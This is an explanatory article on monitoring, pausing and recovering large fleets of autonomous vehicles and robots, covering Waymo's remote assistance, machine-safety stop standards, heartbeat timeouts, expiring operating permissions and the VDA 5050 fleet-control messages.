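# Overseeing and Shutting Down Large Fleets of Autonomous Machines

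## What is a fleet, and what does overseeing one involve?

A fleet of autonomous machines is a large number of driverless vehicles or robots that one operator runs, usually on shared software and communications. Robotaxis, haul trucks in open-pit mines, warehouse robots and delivery drones now work in fleets, and few people watch over them. In February 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 3,000 cars, which drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. About 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any one time, according to Waymo's blog post *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one agent for every 43 cars, although not every car is on the road at every hour.

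Companies were using fleets of autonomous machines before robotaxis existed. Codelco, Chile's state copper company, started using semi-autonomous underground loaders in 2004 and driverless trucks in 2008, as Singh recounts in *Autonomous Mining Equipment* (2026). In 2012, Amazon bought Kiva, whose robots carry shelves of goods across warehouse floors. The number of machines has grown since then.

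### How large the fleets are

Waymo had about 4,000 cars by October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, paid for partly from $5 billion of new debt (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). The newest count, 4,488, comes from a November safety recall that covered all of the company's driverless cars (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

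The best recent count for mines is 5,684 autonomous haul trucks worldwide in July 2026, 3,843 of them in China. This count, from GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026), is a little high because it includes "autonomous-ready" trucks as well as those already running without drivers. Singh gives 3,832 for July 2025 and a forecast of close to 5,000 by 2030. If the two counts use the same definition, the industry passed the 2030 forecast about four years early.

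Warehouse robots are far more numerous. Amazon alone has over a million, its robotics vice-president Scott Dresser said in an interview reported by the Chinese business site Huxiu (*百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题*, 2026). Most only move goods around. The arms that can pick up an item or a parcel number in the thousands.

The size of delivery drone fleets is harder to determine, because the most useful recent figure is how many aircraft a system can direct, not how many are in the fleet. According to RFID世界网's *外卖员将迎来失业潮* (2026), a trade-site report of a company presentation, the dispatch system of Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, can direct several hundred drones at once. The report adds that one person now watches 50 drones, whereas two pilots used to watch one.

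These figures do not measure the same thing. The mining total spans dozens of companies, and Amazon's million robots work in many separate buildings. The number that matters for oversight is how many machines a single command or fault can reach, which depends on what the machines share. Roy Hill, an Australian iron ore mine, runs 78 driverless trucks, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026), so a supervisor there has that many to oversee. But a mine's trucks may also run on a supplier's software that many other mines use. The Chinese supplier Eacon has installed its driving system on about 3,500 trucks, according to Edstrom's *Battery Electric Use Of China Autonomous Truck Solution Soar* (2026). A flaw in that system could in principle affect any mine that uses it.

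### Monitoring, pausing and recovery

Overseeing a fleet involves three tasks. Monitoring means collecting signals from the machines and their surroundings, and judging whether the fleet is behaving as it should. Pausing means suspending some or all of the fleet's work. Recovery means making stopped machines safe, moving them and returning them to service.

A fleet pause can stop one kind of work while the machines carry on with the rest. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that at least eight of Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026. Waymo sent out a software update on 6 November to reduce the problem, but a few days later three more cars entered lanes that road crews had coned off. California's regulators barred the company from the state's freeways, and Waymo then suspended freeway driving across the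 whole country, as Hogan describes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. The cars kept carrying passengers on local roads and minor highways, so Waymo did not have to collect thousands of stationary cars. The recall that followed was another software update, which the cars received while still in service.

The three tasks conflict with one another. The quickest way to pause a robotaxi is to halt it in its lane, but this causes an immobilisation, which means the machine is stopped where it should not be and cannot continue without help. Somebody must then go and get it. Letting each car finish its trip or pull over at a kerb makes recovery much easier, but it also keeps a possibly faulty machine moving for longer.

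Recovery is also part of routine operation. Amazon's Vulcan arm, which reaches into the high and low compartments of a storage shelf, attempted 5,157 picks between January and March 2025 and completed 4,690 of them, or 90.9%, according to Huxiu. About 19.4% of requests never led to an attempt because the software could not plan the pick and passed the item to a person. The shelf then has to make an extra trip across the floor, which adds to the traffic other robots must get through.

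### The layers of oversight

This work is divided among several layers, from the machine itself to the state. The layers differ in what information they receive and what they can stop.

| Layer | Information it receives | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Onboard safety functions | A few direct signals: an obstacle within a set distance, a press of the stop button, the loss of a heartbeat (a signal that repeats at short intervals) | Its own machine, almost at once |
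| Autonomy software | Whatever the machine's sensors and map supply about its surroundings | Its own machine, by a planned manoeuvre |
| Fleet management system | Position, task, battery level and fault reports for every machine; little about the scene around each | One machine, a zone or the whole fleet, while the network holds |
| Remote staff | Video and data from a machine that needs help; often a fleet-wide display too | Anything from nothing to the whole fleet, depending on the powers the operator grants |
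| Field crews | The machine itself and the street, aisle or pit around it | One machine at a time, by hand |
| Public authorities | Incident reports, complaints, what police officers witness | A kind of operation, such as freeway driving, or the operator's right to run at all |

Onboard safety functions are deliberately simple. A scanner that cuts drive power when something comes too close does not need a network connection or an interpretation of the scene, so it keeps working when more complex layers of the system fail. However, it cannot determine whether the machine is stopping in a good place.

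The autonomy software, which steers the machine and plans its path, chooses where to stop. When an automated vehicle cannot continue its trip, this software should bring it to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, ideally out of traffic. Its weakness is that it can misinterpret a situation. Hogan describes a Waymo car that came up behind a rolling roadblock, in which a California Highway Patrol cruiser weaves slowly across every lane to hold traffic back. The car tried to drive past. Its sensors very probably registered the cruiser, but the software did not recognise what the manoeuvre meant.

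A fleet management system is the central software that assigns tasks and routes, tracks each machine and sends fleet-wide commands. Much of its work resembles ordinary logistics. Edstrom reports that 120 battery-electric trucks share 28 charging points at the Zhundong coal mine in China, where Eacon's system schedules charging based on battery levels, predicted energy use, free chargers and the need to keep the loading machines busy. The system also has the widest reach of any layer of control, since one instruction can redirect or halt every truck on the site. But it depends entirely on communications and can't control a truck that loses its connection, so designers have to rely on the heartbeat signal and the truck's own brakes in that case.

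Remote staff make judgements and field crews do the physical work. At Waymo, ordinary remote agents answer questions from the cars, while a US-based Event Response Team works with the emergency services and manages what happens after a collision. The team also coordinates towing, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Someone still has to drive the tow truck to the car, so the speed of recovery depends on travel time, however good the software is.

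Public authorities mostly learn of trouble afterward, although a police officer at the roadside may be the first person to see it. In the roadblock case, the Highway Patrol held the car back on the spot, while the freeway ban came later and applied to far more cars. The outer layers are generally slower than the inner ones but affect more machines, which is a reason to have all of them.

### Remote assistance, remote driving and continuous monitoring

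The term "remote operator" covers at least three jobs in robotaxi fleets, though public debate often treats them as one. The jobs require different staffing and different networks.

In remote assistance, a distant person answers a machine's question or suggests a path, while the machine keeps control of its own motion. In remote driving, the distant person controls the motion directly. In continuous monitoring, a person watches all the time in case something goes wrong, as a lifeguard does, without waiting for a request for help.

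Waymo places its agents in the assistance category. They respond to requests from the car, and the driving software can use or reject their advice. They do not continuously watch a vehicle or a group of vehicles. In the company's post, a former naval aviator rejects the popular comparison with airline dispatchers because a dispatcher follows a flight from start to finish.

Network delay shows why the distinction matters. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds between a car and its US centres, and 250 milliseconds for staff abroad. If somebody abroad were steering a car at 30 miles an hour, the picture would take a quarter of a second to reach them, and their command would take another quarter of a second if the return leg were as slow. The car would travel nearly seven metres in that time, not counting the person's reaction time. The same delay does no harm when a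 car has stopped behind a parked lorry and needs permission to go round.

Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that it had never used remote driving, but that some US staff could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour to get out of a traffic lane, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The company said this had happened only in training. This is a borderline case, because telling a car to move is closer to driving than to answering a question. However, the low speed removes most of the danger from delay, since a car moving at 2 miles an hour travels less than 30 centimetres in the time a signal takes to reach a US centre and return.

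Senator Markey wrote to seven American operators, including Waymo and Tesla, with 14 questions about how often remote staff intervene, where they work, what qualifications they have and how long the signal takes. The resulting report from the Office of Senator Markey argues that a car with nobody behind the wheel needs "far more rigorous remote assistance safeguards" than one with a human backup. That seems right, and those safeguards would need to cover cases where the machine can't detect that it is in difficulty. A car whose software mistakes a coned-off lane for an open one won't request help, so someone else has to catch the mistake, such as an analyst looking at fleet data or a police officer on the road.

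### Why a fleet is more than many single machines

If 1,000 machines fail independently and each is out of action for one hour in every 1,000, about one machine is down at any given moment. Sometimes none are down and sometimes three or four are, but the chance of ten or more being down together is about one in nine million. A handful of staff can comfortably look after such a fleet.

If each machine is still out of action for one hour in 1,000, but every failure comes from a cause that all the machines share, the average number out of action is still one. However, no machine fails for about six weeks, and then all 1,000 stop for an hour. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or outside event disables many machines at the same time. Statistics on the reliability of a single machine cannot reveal it, because they are the same whether or not the machines fail together.

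Real fleets lie somewhere in between. Reliability engineers measure the mix with the beta factor, the fraction of a machine's failures that come from a shared cause. If each outage in the example lasts an hour, the whole fleet goes down about once every 14 months when beta is 10%, and about once in 11 years when beta is 1%. So even a small fraction of shared failures largely determines how bad the worst day is, and an operator with only a year or two of records may never have seen the whole fleet go down.

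The machines in a fleet share software, maps and a network, which makes the fleet cheap to run but also means that one fault can affect every machine. In November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 cars after eleven incidents of cars in closed lanes. The first eight incidents involved both the fifth and the sixth generation of its driving system, so the newer generation gave no protection. The flaw was in every car but appeared only where a car met a closed lane, so it did not stop all the cars at once. A shared fault of this kind is easy to mistake for a few unrelated errors. The great advantage of shared software is that a single update can repair every car, although the update of 6 November evidently did not repair enough.

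People and equipment can also be a common cause. Seventy agents on duty for 3,000 cars may have no trouble with requests that arrive at random times. But if one event leads one car in 20 to ask for help at once, the 70 agents receive 150 requests, and cars waiting for help may block the road. The mass stoppages of robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan showed this danger. Chargers impose a similar limit. If a pause left all 120 trucks at Zhundong short of power, 28 could charge while 92 waited.

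## What happens when a single machine is told to stop?

A command to stop a fleet can work no better than the stop built into each machine, because each machine has to carry it out. Engineers developed the basic rules for stopping machines around factory machinery, which is fixed to the floor and usually becomes harmless when its power goes off. Those rules fit vehicles, drones and walking robots less well.

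### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* defines the three categories. A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the actuators (the motors, cylinders and other parts that produce motion). A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine slows under control, then cuts it once the machine has stopped. A category 2 stop also slows the machine under control, but leaves the power on afterwards.

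Category 2 leaves the motors powered, which suits routine halts. A warehouse robot that stops to let another cross its path can move off again immediately. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, because if the motors stayed powered, a fault in the controls could restart the machine while somebody was reaching into it.

The designer chooses between Category 0 and Category 1 through a risk assessment. Category 0 requires only that the switch that removes the power works. Category 1 is gentler and often stops a machine sooner than coasting would, because the motors can help with the braking, but it also requires that braking to work.

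### What an emergency stop must do

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), sets the main requirements for an emergency stop. A single human action must trigger the stop, which must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode. It must not disable other protections, such as fire suppression or the release of a trapped person. Once triggered, the stop stays engaged until a person deliberately resets it, and no start command works until then. The reset itself must not start the machine, so restarting takes a separate command.

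A stop that clears itself can be dangerous. In an accident described by OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while a robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signalled the robot to resume, and the robot continued along its programmed path and struck the worker. Even a latched emergency stop is not the right protection for maintenance work. ISO warns against relying on it to prevent an unexpected start, and OSHA's remedy is to isolate the power and lock it off.

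ISO 13850 also requires a design that lets people press the button without first weighing the consequences. That is easy to achieve for a conveyor belt but much harder for a car in the fast lane of a motorway, where the person pressing the button may not know what is coming up behind.

An emergency stop, which a person triggers, supplements guards and sensors but cannot replace them. A device such as a laser scanner triggers a protective stop without human action. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics*, a set of company rules, requires every robot system to have both a protective stop and an independent emergency stop. Each emergency stop button has a span of control, meaning the machinery it stops. This is normally one whole machine, but it can be a section of a machine or a group of machines.

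The 2015 edition of ISO 13850 is still current, although ISO began a periodic review in October 2025. The current version of IEC 60204-1 is the 2016 edition with a 2021 amendment, according to the July series list from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2026). BSI's *Safety of machinery* lists a seventh edition as in development.

### Why the stop path is separate

An ordinary stop command passes through the same software that drives the machine. If that software has frozen, the command may do nothing. Engineers therefore give the emergency stop its own path, typically from the button to a small safety relay or safety controller, then to a switch that cuts the power. The driving software can still send motion commands, but it can't restore the power.

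The separation also makes the stop easier to check. OSHA lists software errors and radio interference as causes of control faults, and notes that safety-related parts face stricter design and testing requirements. A stop circuit has so few possible states that engineers can examine nearly all of them, which they can't do for software that interprets a street and may be updated every few weeks.

Many safety circuits have two channels, so that one can still stop the machine if the other fails. The second channel helps little if a single event disables both, which is called a common-cause failure. IFA (2017), a handbook from the German accident insurers' research institute, lists contamination, overheating and short circuits as possible causes. It describes a points system in which designers of such circuits must score at least 65 out of 100 for their precautions against these failures.

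### How reliable the stop is

ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of a safety function by performance level, from a (the lowest) to e (the highest). Each level corresponds to a range for the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. BSI (2023), describing the 2023 edition, defines a dangerous failure as one that prevents the safety function from working when needed, or makes it less likely to work. Such a failure is not the same as an accident, because the stop may be broken for weeks before anybody presses the button.

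According to IFA, the level a machine needs depends mainly on whether an injury could be irreversible, whether people are exposed to the danger often or for long periods, and whether they could get out of the way. Irreversible injury, frequent exposure and little chance of escape lead to level e. The designer then has to show that the circuit reaches the required level, based on the quality of its components, its structure, its self-tests and its protection against failures that share a cause.

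The ranges below come from *PL (Performance Level)*, a guide by the sensor maker Keyence. The last column applies them to a fleet of 1,000 machines running continuously, or 8.76 million machine-hours a year.

| Performance level | Probability of dangerous failure per hour | Expected dangerous failures a year in 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 88 to 876 |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 26 to 88 |
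| c | 1 to 3 in a million | 9 to 26 |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 0.9 to 9 |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0.09 to 0.9 |

At worst, a single machine at level d averages one dangerous failure every 114 years. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 could have nine a year, and a fleet of a million could have one every hour. Large operators therefore need regular tests that find failed stop circuits before someone needs them.

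The probability covers random hardware failures but not design mistakes, such as a bug in the safety controller's software. IFA calls these mistakes systematic faults, and the standard deals with them through rules on how engineers write and check the software.

### Wireless stops and heartbeats

A mobile machine can carry stop buttons on its body, but a person at a distance needs a radio link, which may fail just as they send the stop command. A heartbeat, a signal sent to the machine at regular intervals, solves this problem because the machine stops when the signal no longer arrives. Strictly speaking, this is an automatic stop, not an emergency stop, since no person triggers it.

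The distance that the machine covers after losing the signal is:

distance travelled = speed × (timeout + reaction time) + braking distance

The timeout is how long the machine waits for a missing heartbeat, and the reaction time is the delay before its brakes take hold. Braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. The values in this example are illustrative assumptions for machines on level ground.

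| | Loaded haul truck | Small warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 11.1 m/s (40 km/h) | 1.5 m/s (5.4 km/h) |
| Timeout | 1 s | 1 s |
| Reaction time | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Deceleration | 1.5 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
| Distance before braking | 16.7 m | 1.65 m |
| Braking distance | 41.2 m | 0.75 m |
| **Total** | **about 58 m** | **2.4 m** |

The truck covers most of its stopping distance while braking, whereas the robot covers most of its distance while waiting for the timeout. Cutting the timeout to 0.2 seconds would halve the robot's total to 1.2 metres but only shorten the truck's to 49. Driving more slowly would reduce the truck's stopping distance far more. At 20 km/h, with the original timeout, it would stop in about 19 metres.

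A short timeout causes false stops. If the system sends ten heartbeats a second and loses 1% of them at random, a machine that stops after two missed beats in a row would make about 86 false stops a day, while one that waits for ten would make almost none. Real losses tend to come in bursts, for example when a truck passes behind a pit wall, so even a longer timeout will cause some false stops. A network outage will also stop every machine that depends on the signal.

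IEC 62745, the current standard for wireless operator controls, distinguishes an emergency stop, a general safe stop and an automatic stop (IEC, 2017). National committees finished voting on a draft second edition in February 2026, and publication is due in June 2027. The draft, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), has a section on cybersecurity and grades protection against two kinds of attack. One is jamming, which stops a machine that needs a regular heartbeat signal to keep running. The other is recording a valid signal and replaying it later, which could be worse because a replayed heartbeat might keep a machine moving after the real one has stopped. The draft covers links between an operator's control station and a machine, but not wireless links between other parts of machines, so automatic messages from a fleet management system seem to fall largely outside its scope.

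An inactive portable stop button can also look like an active one. ISO 13850 requires people to be able to tell them apart, and some manufacturers light up the active button. IFA's *Differentiation between active and inactive emergency stop by illumination* (2019) points out that the light can be wrong too. A lit button that does nothing is more dangerous, because somebody will rely on it, than a working button that is dark, which may delay them a few seconds while they look for another.

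### Warehouse trucks

Driverless industrial trucks fit the factory rules better than other mobile machines do. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the standard numbered ISO 3691-4, covers automated guided vehicles, autonomous mobile robots and similar carriers. It has clauses on emergency stops and on detecting people in the truck's path, and it includes ISO 13850 in its requirements. A truck may have a "virtual bumper", a sensor that detects an obstacle without touching it, so that the truck can stop, slow down or change its path.

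Stopping a truck works well here partly because the operator controls the surroundings. ISO defines the floor as a level, smooth, prepared surface, and its standard sets requirements for preparing the areas where trucks run. The standard does not cover public roads or trucks intended for spaces open to the general public. Under these conditions, a stationary truck may block an aisle but is unlikely to roll away or cause a crash.

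Loss of power needs separate treatment. A table from the Slovak Office of Standards, Metrology and Testing matches the clauses of ISO 3691-4 to legal duties for machinery. For a failed power supply, it lists the clauses on electrical equipment, braking and the avoidance of automatic restart. A truck that loses power should therefore brake and should not drive off by itself when the power returns.

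### Road vehicles and the minimal risk condition

A car that stops in a traffic lane can cause a crash behind it or hold up an ambulance. An automated vehicle should therefore reach a minimal risk condition, a term from J3016, the document in which the engineering society SAE International defines the levels of driving automation. The definition requires the stop to reduce the risk of a crash. But it sets no minimum standard for where the vehicle stops and doesn't cover obstruction, so a car standing in a junction with its hazard lights on could arguably qualify.

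In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith argues that the definition should set a minimum standard that a stop must meet to count. Smith, a legal scholar, had been pressing for this for four years when Waymo's cars stopped in junctions and traffic lanes during a power cut in San Francisco. Smith bases the classification on what a car does while it waits for remote assistance. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, it is level 4, where the system needs no human to take over. If it pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not, it is arguably level 3.

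Level 3 would be an awkward label for a robotaxi, because it assumes a person is ready to take over and a robotaxi has nobody at the wheel. The label could also affect what the company may tell regulators and the public about its cars.

One objection is that stopping in the lane is sometimes the least bad choice. A car that has lost most of its sensors should not cross two lanes of traffic to reach the hard shoulder, and a tunnel may have no shoulder at all. Smith's comparison with a human driver addresses much of this, since a person whose engine dies in a tunnel also stops there, but it does not settle how long a pause can last. A three-second pause at a junction is ordinary driving, while a ten-minute one is an obstruction, so a workable floor would probably need a time limit as well as a rule about where the car may stop.

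SAE may instead change the term to "mitigated risk condition", which Smith regrets. The new term would be weaker, because a mitigated risk is only lower than it would otherwise have been. With "minimal", people can at least ask whether the car had a better place to stop.

Some companies already want their vehicles to do more than stop in the lane. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in the United States, requires them to stay safe when a remote assistant does not answer. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives the example of pulling safely off the freeway. This is a design requirement, and the company gives no figures on how often its trucks meet it.

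### Machines that need power to stay safe

ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to halt hazardous movement without creating new hazards, and it exempts machines whose risk an emergency stop would not reduce. Both provisions matter when a machine needs power to hold itself up or in place.

A haul truck going down a ramp is a fairly simple case. If the ramp drops one metre in every ten, gravity cancels about 1 m/s² of the 1.5 m/s² deceleration assumed earlier, and the stopping distance from 40 km/h grows from 58 metres to about 135. Once the truck has stopped, its brakes must hold the load even if the engine and electronics have failed. Designers can use spring-applied brakes that hydraulic pressure holds open, so a loss of pressure clamps them shut. ISO notes that some equipment, including braking devices, may have to keep running during an emergency stop.

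A multirotor delivery drone cannot safely perform a category 0 stop in the air. If it lost all power at 50 metres, it would hit the ground about three seconds later at roughly 110 km/h, ignoring air resistance. The safe response to a stop command is usually a controlled landing, which takes time, battery charge and a clear patch of ground. Hovering gives the operator time to decide, but only until the battery runs low.

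Legged robots are harder to stop safely. A humanoid robot balances by constantly adjusting its joints, so cutting the power may make it fall on whoever pressed the button. It could crouch or sit down before switching off, which would be a category 1 stop. But this depends on the balance controller, and a fault in that controller may be the reason for the stop. A fully separate stop path can cut the power but cannot keep the robot upright. The designer therefore has to make part of the balancing system as dependable as a safety circuit, or keep people out of the area where the robot could fall.

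ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", according to its abstract, ISO's *Robotics*. These robots may have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. According to ISO's proposal, the standard is meant to fill a gap, because ISO 3691-4 excludes self-balancing robots and ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, does not deal with the risks of moving around. Companies were already using such robots when the proposal was written.

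In mid-2026 the text was still a committee draft, open for comment and not yet binding. Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, from a company in the working group, dates the start of development to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which would put publication in about mid-2028. AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026) lists stability, falls and unpredictable motion among the new challenges with legged machines.

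Even the finished standard will cover only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It will not cover homes or robots that a person steers entirely by remote control. A second part, on fitting the robots into particular workplaces, is planned. For now, a company that puts humanoid robots in a warehouse has no dedicated international standard for how they should stop.

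## How can a whole fleet be stopped at once?

At any moment, the machines in a fleet are in different situations. If an operator halts every robotaxi where it is, a parked car is unaffected, a car in a tunnel strands its passenger, and a car halfway across a junction blocks traffic. Operators therefore need several commands of different strength and a way to check whether each machine has carried them out.

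### Commands from mild to strong

| Command | Main cost | When it is the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Accept no new tasks | Lost work, and machines already on a task carry on | Staff, chargers or road space are short, but the machines drive properly |
| Avoid an area | Longer routes and no service inside the area | A fire, a flood or a blocked aisle |
| Finish the task and park | A wait as long as the longest unfinished task | A suspected fault with no sign of immediate danger |
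| Pull over now | Passengers and loads end up in the wrong place | Machines can safely drive a short distance but should not go further |
| Return to base in groups | More driving, often for hours | The driving is sound, but parked machines would be in the way |
| Halt everything | Machines stand in lanes, junctions and aisles until somebody clears them | Any further movement is more dangerous than stopping anywhere |

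The order in the table is only approximate, because returning to base takes a machine out of service for longer than pulling over but also involves much more driving. That makes it the wrong command if the fault is in the driving. An operator can also use several commands in turn. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and then brought them back to depots in waves, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

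The groups matter because a depot can only take in so many machines at a time. If 600 cars must pass through a gate that admits two a minute, the last one gets in after five hours. Sending all 600 at once would not shorten that and would move the queue onto the street.

An order to pull over works only if there is somewhere to pull over and the car can get there. An ISO standard classifies minimal risk manoeuvres, which bring an automated vehicle to a minimal risk condition, but it sets minimum requirements and test procedures only for the two simplest types, a straight stop and an in-lane stop. An operator who wants cars to stop at the kerb needs tests from another source.

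A command to halt every vehicle is the hardest to justify on a public road. Fortune (2025) reported that during the power cut some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve round them. Nobody had sent the fleet a halt command, but such a command would leave many cars in the same position.

In a mine, by contrast, a halt command is a standard safety feature. ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017) requires any remote supervision system to have an "all-stop", which halts every autonomous machine under the operator's control. No machine may move again until an operator intervenes. The standard also calls for suppliers to state the expected and maximum delay before the brakes come on. At 40 km/h, each second of delay adds about 11 metres to a truck's stopping distance. ISO confirmed the current edition, *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019),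 in 2024.

According to Caterpillar's *Safely boosting your bottom line*, everyone who enters the autonomous zone of a mine that uses Caterpillar's system carries a device that immediately stops all the autonomous machines in the area. The company also says that hundreds of trucks and support machines can work in one zone, so using the device even once could be very expensive. The design is still reasonable because a stopped truck on a private haul road rarely endangers anyone.

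### Counting the machines that confirm

The obvious way to stop a fleet is to send every machine a stop command and count the acknowledgements. If 99.5% of 3,000 machines confirm, 2,985 have stopped and 15 are unaccounted for.

The 15 machines that did not reply may be in quite different states. The command may never have arrived, or it may have arrived and the reply got lost. One machine may be switched off in a workshop, while another is still moving with frozen software. The control centre cannot tell these cases apart, because it receives no reply in any of them.

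The centre can send the command again, provided that receiving it twice has the same effect as receiving it once. If 0.5% of attempts failed at random, a second attempt would almost always reach the remaining machines, since on average only 0.075 machines would miss both. But failures are often not random. A car in an underground car park that missed the first command will probably miss the next one for the same reason. Staff then have to work from its last known position, and a car travelling at 30 miles an hour can get 800 metres further away every minute.

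The count also depends on a correct list of the machines that should reply. A display that includes only connected machines could show 100% while 15 are missing. A reply is useful only if it confirms that the machine has stopped, because a machine can receive a command and then fail to carry it out.

*Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum, listed a machine's failure to stop on command as an incident that mines had to report, although they did not have to report a failure to start on command.

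### Permission that runs out

The centre can give each machine a short-lived permission to operate and keep renewing it, rather than sending a stop command. A machine might hold a five-minute permission that the centre renews every minute. Each machine stops when its permission runs out, so the centre can stop the whole fleet by no longer renewing permissions.

Letting permissions expire stops the machines that a stop command misses, because a car that has lost contact can't receive a renewal. The heartbeat on a single machine works the same way over about a second. A fleet permission lasts longer, and the centre can set conditions for renewing it, such as requiring each machine to have the latest map.

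The drawback is that the whole fleet depends on the service that issues the permissions. A service that is up 99.95% of the time is down for about 4.4 hours a year. Any outage that lasts longer than a permission does halts every machine, so the number of halts depends on how those 4.4 hours are spread over the year.

| Pattern of outages in a year | Fleet halts with a 30-second permission | Fleet halts with a 5-minute permission |
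|---|---|---|
| 263 outages of 1 minute | 263 | 0 |
| 26 outages of 10 minutes | 26 | 26 |
| 1 outage of 4.4 hours | 1 | 1 |

Restarting the fleet may take more time than the outages do. If the fleet needs half an hour to restart after each halt, it would lose about 130 hours of work over 263 halts, or 30 times the total length of the outages that caused them.

A longer permission avoids most of these halts but lets a machine travel further after the centre decides to stop it. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers about 400 metres in 30 seconds and 4 kilometres in five minutes.

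Combining the two designs avoids much of this problem. The centre sends a stop command and ends renewals at the same time, so 2,985 machines stop within seconds and the other 15 within five minutes. It must withhold renewals from every machine, because one that missed the stop command could otherwise receive the next renewal and keep driving. The timer also needs to run separately from the driving software, since a frozen program may never detect that its permission has expired.

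What a machine does when its permission expires should depend on where it works. A warehouse robot can usually just stop. A haul truck can too, although Cisco, which sells networks to mines, warns that an emergency stop triggered by a lost connection can have a "daisy-chain effect". On a narrow haul road, for instance, every truck behind the stopped one has to wait. A robotaxi should park and a drone should land. If every car in a road fleet stopped in its lane when its permission expired, a software outage would block streets across the city. It is better for road fleets to shut down gradually, for example by taking no new passengers after a minute without renewal and parking after five.

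### Stopping part of a fleet

Most faults don't affect every machine, and stopping fewer machines causes less disruption. An operator can select machines by location, software or current activity.

Stopping all the machines in one zone suits a danger in the surroundings, such as a gas leak. The Western Australian code says that a mine's emergency procedures should make it possible to isolate all or part of the autonomous area. The operator has to decide what the machines already inside should do, since they may need to leave rather than stop. The operator must also allow a margin for errors in the machines' reported positions.

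When an update is faulty, the operator can stop only the machines running that software version. This works best when the operator has released the update to a small group first, because the rest of the fleet can then keep running the old version.

Stopping machines by task type suits a fault that appears only in certain work. Waymo did this when it suspended freeway driving. Cars with either generation of its driving system had entered closed lanes, so stopping only one generation would have left faulty cars on the freeways. Waymo could suspend freeway driving without knowing which cars had the fault, because it knew where the fault appeared.

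A stop by version has no such protection against a wrong list. If 600 of 3,000 machines run a faulty version and the operator's records are wrong for 2% of machines, the stop misses 12 faulty machines and needlessly halts 48 sound ones. A wrong diagnosis is worse, because if the real cause is a map or a batch of sensors that other machines share, the operator may stop 600 machines and leave hundreds of faulty ones running. The records therefore need to cover maps, sensors and network suppliers as well as software.

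The choice between a narrow and a wide stop depends on whether pausing the extra machines would cost more than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose pausing the other 2,400 machines for an hour would cost $50,000, and there is a 10% chance they share the fault. Pausing them is worthwhile if a shared fault would do more than $500,000 of harm in that hour. One serious injury could exceed that figure, so for a dangerous fault it makes sense to stop widely, then release each group once there is evidence that it doesn't have the fault. If a fault only wastes time, the operator can start with the narrow stop and widen it if necessary.

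### How VDA 5050 carries the commands

A warehouse may have robots from several manufacturers, so its control system needs a common way to stop them all. VDA 5050 is an open interface for this purpose. The German car industry association VDA developed it with the engineering association VDMA. VDA (2026) announced version 3.0 in April 2026. An institute at the university KIT leads the technical work, and KIT's *What is the VDA 5050?* lists 3.0.0 as the current release.

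*Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), a specification from VDA, describes the messages that the control system and the robots send each other over a wireless network. The messages pass through a server called a broker. Four of them can stop a robot from working.

| Message | What the robot does | How it gets back to work |
|---|---|---|
| startPause | Stops driving at once and keeps its order | stopPause |
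| cancelOrder | Stops as soon as possible and drops its order | A new order |
| startHibernation | Stops, drops its order and stays connected in a low-power state | stopHibernation (or a preset wake-up time), then a new order |
| shutdown | Disconnects, but only if it is already idle | No message in the interface can restart it |

Every robot must support startPause, stopPause and cancelOrder. A pause is the best match for "halt everything", since the robots keep a record of what they were doing. But actions that the manufacturer has marked as impossible to pause will continue, so a robot that has stopped driving may still be moving a load. The milder commands need no special message, because the control system can stop issuing orders or send a robot an order that ends at a parking place.

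The control system sends these commands on a "best effort" basis, without a delivery check at the network level. The robot confirms them in its state message, which it sends whenever something important changes and at least every 30 seconds. This stop-and-acknowledge design distinguishes receiving a command from completing it. For startPause, "running" means the robot is preparing to pause, "finished" means it is no longer moving, and "failed" means it could not pause, for example because a hardware switch overrode the command.

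A fleet-wide pause does not cover every robot. While a person is controlling a robot by hand, the control system must not send it the startPause command. A hibernating robot does not respond to the command, but it isn't moving. An operator who counts acknowledgements has to allow for both groups.

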